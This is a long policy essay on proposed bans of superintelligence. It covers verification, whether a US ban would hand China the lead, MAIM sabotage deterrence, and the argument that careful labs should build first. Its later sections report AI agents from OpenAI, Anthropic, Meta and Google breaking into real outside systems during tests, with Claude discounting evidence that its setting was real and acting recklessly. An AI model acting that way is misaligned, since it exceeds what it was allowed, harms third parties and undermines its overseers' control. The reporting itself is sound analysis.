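Precedents suggest that agreeing on how to verify a ban can take decades. Countries banned the use of chemical weapons in war in 1925 but did not agree on inspections until 1993. Negotiators spent six years on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because inspections might expose military and commercial secrets.

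An AI ban could not wait that long for verification. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a cheater who starts later catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months for a cheater who starts when the pause begins, but less than six for one who starts two years later, and deterring the later cheater takes about twice as much monitoring.

A treaty could limit the harm from an unverified ban by ending automatically after, say, 18 months unless the parties had agreed on inspections. The deadline would limit how long an honest country was exposed to cheating by others, and would make it harder for a government to take credit for a ban while blocking inspections. But a fixed end date would also encourage everyone to stockpile chips for the restart, so the treaty would also have to limit new chips, which are one of the few things governments can already begin to count.

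## Whether a ban would hand the lead to China

A treaty on superintelligence needs China's signature, but the Act would take effect without it. ITIF objected that "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does", and that the Act would "hand Beijing a strategic advantage". American officials use the same argument against slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the negotiation with China over AI, said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Dean Ball argues, with less focus on China, that somebody will build superintelligence anyway without worldwide coordination.

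The argument depends on five claims: the ban would bind only the United States and perhaps its allies, China would carry on, China could catch up, whoever led would gain lasting power, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger of building superintelligence at all.

### Whom the ban would bind

ITIF is right that the Act is unilateral. It would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, but American developers would have to stop even if every other country refused.

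Congress could instead write a ban on superintelligence that begins only once the president certifies that China has adopted equally strict limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a similar condition. It came into force only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals had ratified it. China would gain no lead from such a ban, but either government could keep the ban from taking effect by waiting.

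How much the United States would give up also depends on what it bans. ITIF's statement is about "advanced AI", but a ban on superintelligence alone would leave American companies free to build and sell everything short of it. The Act would also bar them from training new models on the scale of today's best while its pause lasted. So the pause and the list of precursor traits would threaten the American lead long before the ban on superintelligence did.

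### Whether China would continue

Chinese leaders talk more readily than American leaders about keeping AI under human control. At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that governments should "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). On the same day, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi repeated his point in November, the same month that the Communist Party journal published its warning about human survival.

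But Xi did not propose stopping anything. Someone who believes that people can control superintelligence could call for human control and build it anyway.

China's policy documents say little about superintelligence. The AI Plus plan, which the State Council published in August 2025, is mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services. Its targets for adoption of AI devices and agents are more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A safety framework that a Chinese standards body issued the following month lists loss of human control among AI's risks, but it doesn't limit how capable companies can make their AI.

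Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in these documents. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a starting point and the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is human-level AI. The Chinese government has not told either man to stop pursuing these goals.

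The Chinese government does seem to regard AI as an asset worth guarding. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. The proposal would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would not limit what Chinese laboratories build.

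If China's leaders decided to stop superintelligence development, they could probably stop most of the industry. In 2021 they banned bitcoin mining, which also depends on large halls full of power-hungry chips. China had about three-quarters of the world's mining in 2019. University of Cambridge estimates put its share at zero that summer but at about a fifth by September, apparently because miners were operating in secret. Bitcoin had no military value, so it was much easier to give up than superintelligence would be.

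ITIF's prediction is therefore probably right if the United States stops alone. Nothing China's leaders have said suggests that they would follow. But ITIF's statement gives no evidence about whether they would stop at the same time as the United States under a treaty.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. Chinese models have since narrowed the gap on general benchmarks. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The figure was about 3% by October, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

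A government test in July found a much larger gap. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3 and said it was comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), thought it was probably the most capable Chinese model. But when the British and American governments' AI testing bodies tested its hacking ability, K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software weakness into a working attack.

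Both measurements could be accurate. Companies tune their models for popular benchmarks, and many of the best models now score near the top of those tests, so they look closer in ability than they are. K3 could also be unusually weak at hacking.

Another possible reason is that Chinese companies learn from American models. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models. In the usual method, called distillation, a company asks a rival's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can produce a good imitation cheaply, but it may do worse on tasks that the questions didn't cover.

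The committee presents this as a reason for the United States to defend its lead. It also weakens the prediction that China would race ahead during an American ban, because American companies would stop producing better models for Chinese companies to copy, the effect Gan's model describes. Once Chinese companies had caught up, they would have to make further advances themselves. They could probably make some, since DeepSeek has published original training methods that researchers elsewhere have adopted.

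These scores are hard to convert into months. Suppose the best American model scores 80 on some benchmark and a Chinese model is 6% behind, at about 75. If scores rise by one point a month, the Chinese model is about five months behind. If they rise by half a point a month, it is almost ten months behind. Six months still looks like a reasonable guess, but it is not a measurement.

### China's access to chips

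The best Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the H200, announced in 2023. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". He was defending the administration's export controls, so he had a reason to say this. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened those controls again, including on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

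Advanced American chips reach China despite the controls. Besides the smuggling described earlier, CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) reports that a scandal over these chips divided Trump's Cabinet that month.

A rough calculation shows why chip controls would slow China without stopping it. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations per second during training, 100,000 of them would reach 10^27 operations in about four months. That is ten times the 10^26 operations that the largest training runs had passed by 2025. By the lowest estimate, smugglers had already brought 100,000 H100s into China.

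Those chips are not all in one place, however, and their owners use them for other things. Developers also need a lot of computing power for experiments and for running finished models. Bloomberg Intelligence says that Chinese companies make do with less by favouring efficiency, which sometimes reduces performance. An American ban would leave American export controls in force, and the Act calls for more. China would then be trying to overtake the United States, which would have stopped, with far fewer chips than the Americans own. It might well succeed, but six months seems too short to reach superintelligence, as opposed to matching the models that Americans had when they stopped.

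### Why both sides cite the short lead

Opponents of a ban say that a six-month American lead is too short to allow a pause. If Chinese progress continued at its present pace, a one-year pause would put the United States six months behind. At the recent growth rate of METR's time horizons, a model six months behind the best would have a horizon of about eight and a half hours, compared with 27 hours for the best model.

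Supporters of a ban can use the same six-month figure to argue for one. If the lead is that short, a developer that spends seven months on a safety problem loses it, so racing leaves very little time to be careful. A country with a three-year lead could spend two years making sure that its systems were safe, but the United States can't do that, and new export controls are unlikely to gain it that much time. On this view, only an agreement with China can provide enough time, and a short lead should make both governments more willing to sign one because neither can be confident of winning.

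Supporters can take some encouragement from Cold War history. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting long-range nuclear missiles and missile defences in 1972, when their arsenals had become roughly equal. In the late 1940s, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union had little reason to accept a permanent disadvantage, and it rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy.

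The dispute therefore depends on whether an agreement is possible. If it isn't, the short lead is a good reason not to stop alone, at least for anyone who thinks winning the race would be worthwhile.

### Whether the leader would gain lasting power

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, until the first Soviet test in 1949. The United States did not use it to stop the Soviet programme, because that would have meant starting another war. A country that built superintelligence six months before its rival could keep its advantage only by disabling the rival's project in those six months or pulling so far ahead that the rival never caught up.

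Recursive self-improvement makes the second possibility more plausible, because AI, unlike an atomic bomb, could design its own successor. If automated research halved the doubling time of time horizons to 1.8 months, a six-month lead would mean a tenfold difference in horizon, compared with about threefold at today's pace. But a faster pace also leaves less time to check each new model, so the risk of losing control is highest in the same circumstances where winning matters most.

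Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a race for superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous. A state would race because it expected a decisive military advantage, but its rival would foresee that advantage and might attack to prevent it. Any technology powerful enough to defeat another great power might also be powerful enough to escape its builder's control.

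China can gain more ordinary kinds of power without superintelligence. The House committee compares Chinese AI to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to pay for its removal. The committee found that American businesses across much of the economy already use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that no American model matches them on both price and performance. This worry is reasonable, but China is winning that market without any American ban. A pause like the one in the Act would make the problem worse, while a ban limited to superintelligence would barely affect it, since competing with Chinese models such as Kimi doesn't require superintelligence.

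### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the risk

Even a lasting Chinese lead would justify building superintelligence only if building it were no more dangerous than that lead. Des Browne's point about sovereignty implies that no country would benefit from building superintelligence first if nobody could control it.

Most people who make the race argument don't think the danger is certain, so whether a ban is worthwhile depends on how large they think the risk is. Suppose an American values a world led by the United States at 100, one led by China at 40, a world without superintelligence at 80, and extinction at zero. Assume that the United States wins the race if it continues, and that if it bans superintelligence, China builds it unless China agrees to stop or fails. The risk of extinction is the same whoever builds it. The last column shows how likely China must be to stop or fail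 for the American ban to be worthwhile.

| Risk of extinction | Average value of racing | Chance of China stopping or failing that justifies a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | No chance is high enough |
| 30% | 70 | 81% |
| 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 80% | 20 | 17% |

In the row for 50%, for example, a ban is worth 80 if China doesn't build superintelligence and 20 on average if it does. Racing is worth 50, so to match it, a ban needs an even chance that China won't build superintelligence.

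These results depend less on how bad someone thinks a world led by China would be than on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. If they consider such a world as bad as extinction, the chance of success a ban needs at a 50% risk rises only from 50% to 63%. With the original values, lowering the risk to 25% raises the required chance to 90%. So people who argue about whether to let China win often disagree mainly about the danger of superintelligence.

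The table assumes that the Americans would certainly win, which favours racing. If they had only a 70% chance of winning, the threshold at a 50% risk would fall to 35%. But the table also assumes that an American project would be no safer than a Chinese one, which favours a ban and which American developers would dispute.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Whether China stops depends partly on diplomacy, which has moved faster in 2026 than most people expected. At a summit in Beijing in May, the American and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would serve American security by giving Washington insight into Chinese advances and weaknesses. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global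 Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting by November. They set no limits on what either country may build. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created.

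The two governments described the dialogue differently. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it artificial intelligence. The dialogue may therefore have very little to do with superintelligence.

China called its superintelligence dialogue with the US an "important pathway" (*China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026). The US quickly set limits on it. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A verified ban would require something Kratsios would surely call global governance.

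Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, BigGo Finance reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Disputes over chips and export controls remained, as Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

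The most definite result was a pledge about military AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself. The Chinese account, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but doesn't mention the pledge. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither Bessent's account nor the Chinese one reports any exchange of testing methods.

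Three summits in one year produced no limits on AI, as ITIF can point out, but neither leader was seeking any. Trump opposes strong regulation at home, and no American government has yet offered China a mutual ban, so nobody knows how China would respond.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

Sanders compares the agreement he wants with those of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who limited nuclear weapons although their countries were bitter rivals. Their governments trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do now, but in 1987 they signed a treaty to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each had inspectors living outside one of the other's missile factories.

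An opponent of the Act could use the same history. Reagan gave up American missiles only when the Soviet Union agreed to give up its own. The United States began deploying new missiles in Europe in 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out, and the treaty came four years later, when each side had something to trade. An American ban already in force would leave the United States with less to offer, because China would get the American half of the bargain whether or not it signed a treaty.

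That is a good argument about the order of events. Supporters can answer that the United States could still offer China things such as access to chips, and that a later Congress could repeal the ban if China refused. But the Act describes its ban as permanent, which makes the threat to repeal it less believable.

Reagan and Gorbachev's failure in Reykjavik in October 1986 may be the closer parallel. They nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Reagan would not confine his planned missile defence system to the laboratory. He hoped the system would make the United States safe from attack, and Gorbachev feared that it would. Governments may find superintelligence just as hard to give up, for the same reason. The missile defence Reagan wanted never worked, so neither side lost much by leaving it unrestricted, but nobody can count on superintelligence failing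 too.

### Threatening sabotage instead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a different way to restrain a rival. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a system that could dominate it. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

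A government would begin by spying on its rival's progress. It could then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, perhaps by corrupting the data or making chips fail. If that did not work, it could openly attack power stations or the data centres, and bomb them as a last resort. Data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide, so destroying one is much easier than defending it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

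MAIM doesn't require a treaty or a halt to ordinary AI development in either country. A country that banned superintelligence at home could still threaten to sabotage a foreign project, so it would not have to accept that the other side would win. ITIF's statement leaves out this option.

The main criticism is that governments may not know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but they cannot show that a laboratory has found a much better training method. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, could not say very precisely how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Spies in a hostile country would know less. If they missed a real danger, their government would make its threat too late. A false alarm might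 lead it to bomb a data centre doing harmless work, such as translation.

A mistaken attack could start a war between nuclear powers, so the rival may doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Mutual assured destruction worked partly because everyone could recognise a nuclear attack, whereas progress towards superintelligence is gradual, with no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable.

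Hendrycks has replied that deterrence doesn't require perfect intelligence on rival projects, since a government that is unsure what its rival will tolerate has a reason to stay well short of provoking it. This is plausible for very large projects with thousands of staff, but less so as better algorithms let smaller projects do the same work.

A treaty and MAIM may need each other. A treaty would state clearly what counts as intolerable, and its inspectors would provide evidence that spies could not. Without one, each government would have to judge the danger alone and under pressure. MAIM's threat of sabotage would in turn give a government tempted to cheat a reason besides sanctions to comply. The threat may not be enough by itself. Wang, who helped devise MAIM, joined Meta to lead its superintelligence laboratory about three months after the proposal appeared, so the threat evidently did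 not persuade him that building superintelligence was pointless.

### Which bans the objection defeats

The objection that a ban would hand China the lead does not apply to the Statement, which has no legal force, and barely applies to the British bill. Britain's most important laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company that could move the work to California, and the other American developers would carry on. The bill might drive an industry out of Britain without giving China the lead.

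The objection weighs most heavily against the Act. If China kept going, the pause could cause American companies to lose their lead within a year or so. Even if a president ended the pause quickly, the ban on precursor traits would remain. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 80% might still accept these drawbacks for a fairly small chance of Chinese restraint, but someone who puts it at 10% should not. Most members of Congress are probably closer to 10%.

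Casar's narrower bill is less open to this objection. American companies could keep training and selling larger models, and would lose only the speed that comes from letting AI run AI research. But that may be most of their speed, in which case China could still overtake them by automating its own research.

A law that took effect only when China accepted the same limits would avoid the objection almost entirely. So would a treaty with inspections, except for any cheating the inspectors missed. A treaty without inspections would only partly avoid it. The difficulty with all three is getting China to agree before somebody builds superintelligence. The next chance to raise the issue is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

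## The argument that careful developers should build it first

Many of the people building frontier AI agree that it could be disastrous. They generally say they are building it anyway because they expect somebody to build superintelligence and want it to be somebody careful. On this view, a ban that stops careful companies makes everyone less safe.

Sam Altman used this argument before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that campaigning for safety would not be enough and that the company had to be at the cutting edge. Several senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic calls its work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused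 developers should be at the frontier.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also gives a research reason for careful developers to build advanced models. Some dangers may appear only in models close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. A safety laboratory that studied only small models might spend years on the wrong problems.

Dario Amodei also expects a leading company to influence the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and that they compete with it for the same staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

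The argument holds only if someone will build superintelligence whatever the careful company does, and if developers differ a good deal in how careful they are. Being at the front must also give the careful company real influence over safety, and its presence must not speed up the race so much that it does more harm than good.

### When joining the race reduces the risk

A newcomer reduces the risk of catastrophe if

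p × (R − C) > A

where p is the chance that the newcomer builds superintelligence first, R is the risk if a rival does, C is the risk if the newcomer does, and A is the risk added by a faster race.

Suppose the newcomer has a 40% chance of being first. Its system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, compared with 20% for a rival's, but its entry speeds up the race, which adds 5 percentage points whoever wins. The average risk with the newcomer is 16% before the faster race raises it to 21%, compared with 20% if the newcomer stays out. Its entry therefore increases the risk by 1 percentage point, even though its system is safer than its rivals'.

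Fairly small changes reverse the result.

| Assumption changed | Risk with the newcomer | Compared with 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1 point worse |
| Newcomer has a 60% chance of being first | 19% | 1 point better |
| Newcomer's own risk is 5% | 19% | 1 point better |
| Faster race adds only 2 points | 18% | 2 points better |
| Rivals copy the newcomer and cut their risk to 17% | 19.2% | 0.8 points better |
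| Newcomer is no more careful than its rivals | 25% | 5 points worse |

The fifth row represents Amodei's Race to the Top. With the other figures unchanged, the newcomer has to reduce its rivals' risk by only about 1.7 points to justify joining. The last row shows what happens if the founders are wrong about how careful they will be. That mistake is easy to imagine, since people rarely start a company expecting to be careless.

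In this model, the benefit of joining can also shrink when several careful companies join. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders wanted one to OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever later co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Each company could take some of its chance of winning from a developer that was already careful. If half of the newcomer's 40% came from a rival as safe as itself, the benefit of joining would fall from 4 points to 2, while the race might speed up just as much.

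A company already at the frontier faces a different decision, because it can't undo everything it did by joining. If it closed, rivals could hire its researchers and keep using its published methods. Suppose closing removed only 3 of the 5 percentage points of risk it had added. The risk would rise from 21% to 22%, so the company should stay even though it should never have started. This is probably the best version of the argument for Anthropic and OpenAI today, but it doesn't justify starting another frontier laboratory.

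### How much joining speeds up the race

Anthropic saw early the danger that safety research could accelerate the deployment of dangerous technology, and wrote in 2023 that this must not happen. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude to the public in March 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the race by some months but didn't prevent it.

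Anthropic no longer stays behind. Amodei now accepts that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and encouraging others to do both. He thinks Anthropic could race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees that this would work to some extent, but less powerfully.

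Nobody has measured how much Anthropic or OpenAI has sped up the field, so A in the model is mostly guesswork. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's core views, Matuschak complains that Anthropic hardly discussed the question. He points out that its founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to accelerate, and that the company didn't explain why they would resist them.

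### Whether the leading developers are more careful

Some developers are more careful than others. In the Future of Life Institute's safety index of summer 2025, a panel of outside experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, while xAI and Meta got a D. But none scored above a D for its plans to keep control of human-level AI. The differences were clearest in areas such as publishing test results and protecting whistleblowers, which may matter less once a model is superintelligent.

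The companies' safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as models become more dangerous, give mixed evidence of how careful they are. Anthropic acted as a careful company should in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons.

Other changes loosened the frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said it would still delay dangerous work if it had a significant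 lead.

This is the argument for building first, applied to a company's own safety rules. It may well be correct, but it makes a careful company's standards depend on what its less careful rivals do. So in the model, C rises towards R as the race gets tighter, and having a careful company in the race helps less.

The incidents of summer 2026 also make the differences look smaller. The most serious was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but models from several other companies also entered real outside systems during tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four such cases. Testers had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left it connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their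 tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did.

Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Incident counts are a poor way to rank the companies, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. But if the most careful developers can't reliably keep today's models inside a test, it is hard to believe that their care would make superintelligence safe.

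In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says every frontier company should act as if OpenAI's incident had happened to it. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

### Whether developers use a lead for safety

A lead reduces the risk only if the leader uses some of it for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this at times. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, as Axios reported in July. In August OpenAI paused some work again after finding that its next model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).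 Anthropic, which has the better reputation for safety, was slower to stop, but it too had paused some training by 2 September, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, adds that no particular security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

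These are real sacrifices for a company in a close race, but they are short. At the rate METR measured, the time horizons of the best models rise by about 30% in six weeks and 9% in 14 days. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. No American company has a lead that long, even over its American rivals, so a careful developer needs its competitors to slow down too.

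Altman is less worried about losing a race. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would do so again, and that he didn't believe the company was locked in a race that prevented it. If he is right, one company can pause without letting careless rivals determine the future, which weakens the case for always staying at the front. However, ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week or so since their leaders called for a slower pace.

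### Whether rivals follow a good example

Rivals have sometimes followed the careful company's lead. Anthropic published the first major safety framework of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind published one the following May. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own.

Something similar happened with outside evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing, employee-like access to check the company's safety practices and report incidents. Altman almost immediately promised to match this, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

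Anthropic gave six METR staff this access in October. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its post *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

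The White House then asked for related steps across the industry. On 29 September President Trump and the companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Musk's xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

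This is good evidence for the Race to the Top, because a commitment by one company spread to its main competitor and then, in a weaker form, to six companies within three months. But the summer's incidents had already put all of them under pressure, so they might have accepted evaluators anyway. Before Amodei published his essay, Altman had told OpenAI's staff that he was open to slowing down, perhaps alongside other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

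Evaluators and auditors mainly make it harder for a company to hide a problem. They don't make a model safe, and a voluntary accord doesn't oblige the company to stop if an evaluation or audit finds a problem. The companies that made the commitments intend to keep building, so the commitments are weak evidence that a good example could persuade anyone to give up superintelligence.

### A ban on one company and a ban on all

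The argument for building first is strongest against a rule that stops only careful developers, such as a voluntary pause by Anthropic. In the model, such a rule removes the company with the 10% risk and leaves those with the 20% risk.

A national ban is different because it stops the careless companies in that country too. The Act would bind xAI and Meta as firmly as Anthropic, so evidence that Anthropic is more careful than they are is not an argument against it. A critic would have to show that the developers still free to build, mostly Chinese ones, are more dangerous than American developers as a group. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu did fail the 2025 safety index. But the index gives credit for public disclosure, and Chinese companies disclose less, so their grades may exaggerate the difference.

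A ban that binds every developer removes the argument's first premise, because nobody needs a careful company to build superintelligence first if nobody may build it. A developer can still object that somebody would cheat. Suppose a secret project would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe, compared with 21% for the open race in the example. The ban would reduce the overall risk if it had more than a 30% chance of preventing such a project. For someone who expects careful companies to reduce the risk of an open race to 3%, that chance would have to be more than 90%.

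Amodei calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about a race. The other two would apply even to a perfectly enforced ban, so they need separate support.

His third reason is the main point of disagreement. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", while Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate. Opinions also differ within Anthropic. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, and that Hubinger put the chance above 10% within ten years. If a careful developer's system carried anything like that risk, being safer than its rivals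 would not justify building it when everyone could stop.

Anthropic has accepted this in principle. In 2023 it said that if nobody could control a system much more capable than people, Anthropic's role would be to sound the alarm so that institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. Amodei says the company would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. But Anthropic also warned that the signs of such a scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot", and neither promise includes a standard for what evidence would be enough.

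### The limits companies say they would accept

Several company leaders have said they would accept limits that apply to everyone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said so most clearly, telling a Bloomberg interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every other company and country joined. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Musk and Altman both responded favourably to Amodei's proposal in September. However, they were endorsing a slower pace, and Altman was careful to say that pacing is not stopping (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

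Amodei had already asked for binding rules in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He added that the most powerful systems might one day need stricter rules, more like those for nuclear materials.

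In September Amodei asked governments to require other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, which none of them can safely do alone. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, so he wants the US government to grant a waiver. Companies that say competition prevents them from slowing down therefore have a point, but Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle without a ban.

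Altman and Amodei asked the UN Security Council for measures short of a ban on superintelligence. Altman asked for international standards, quick and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing them. Amodei wanted countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

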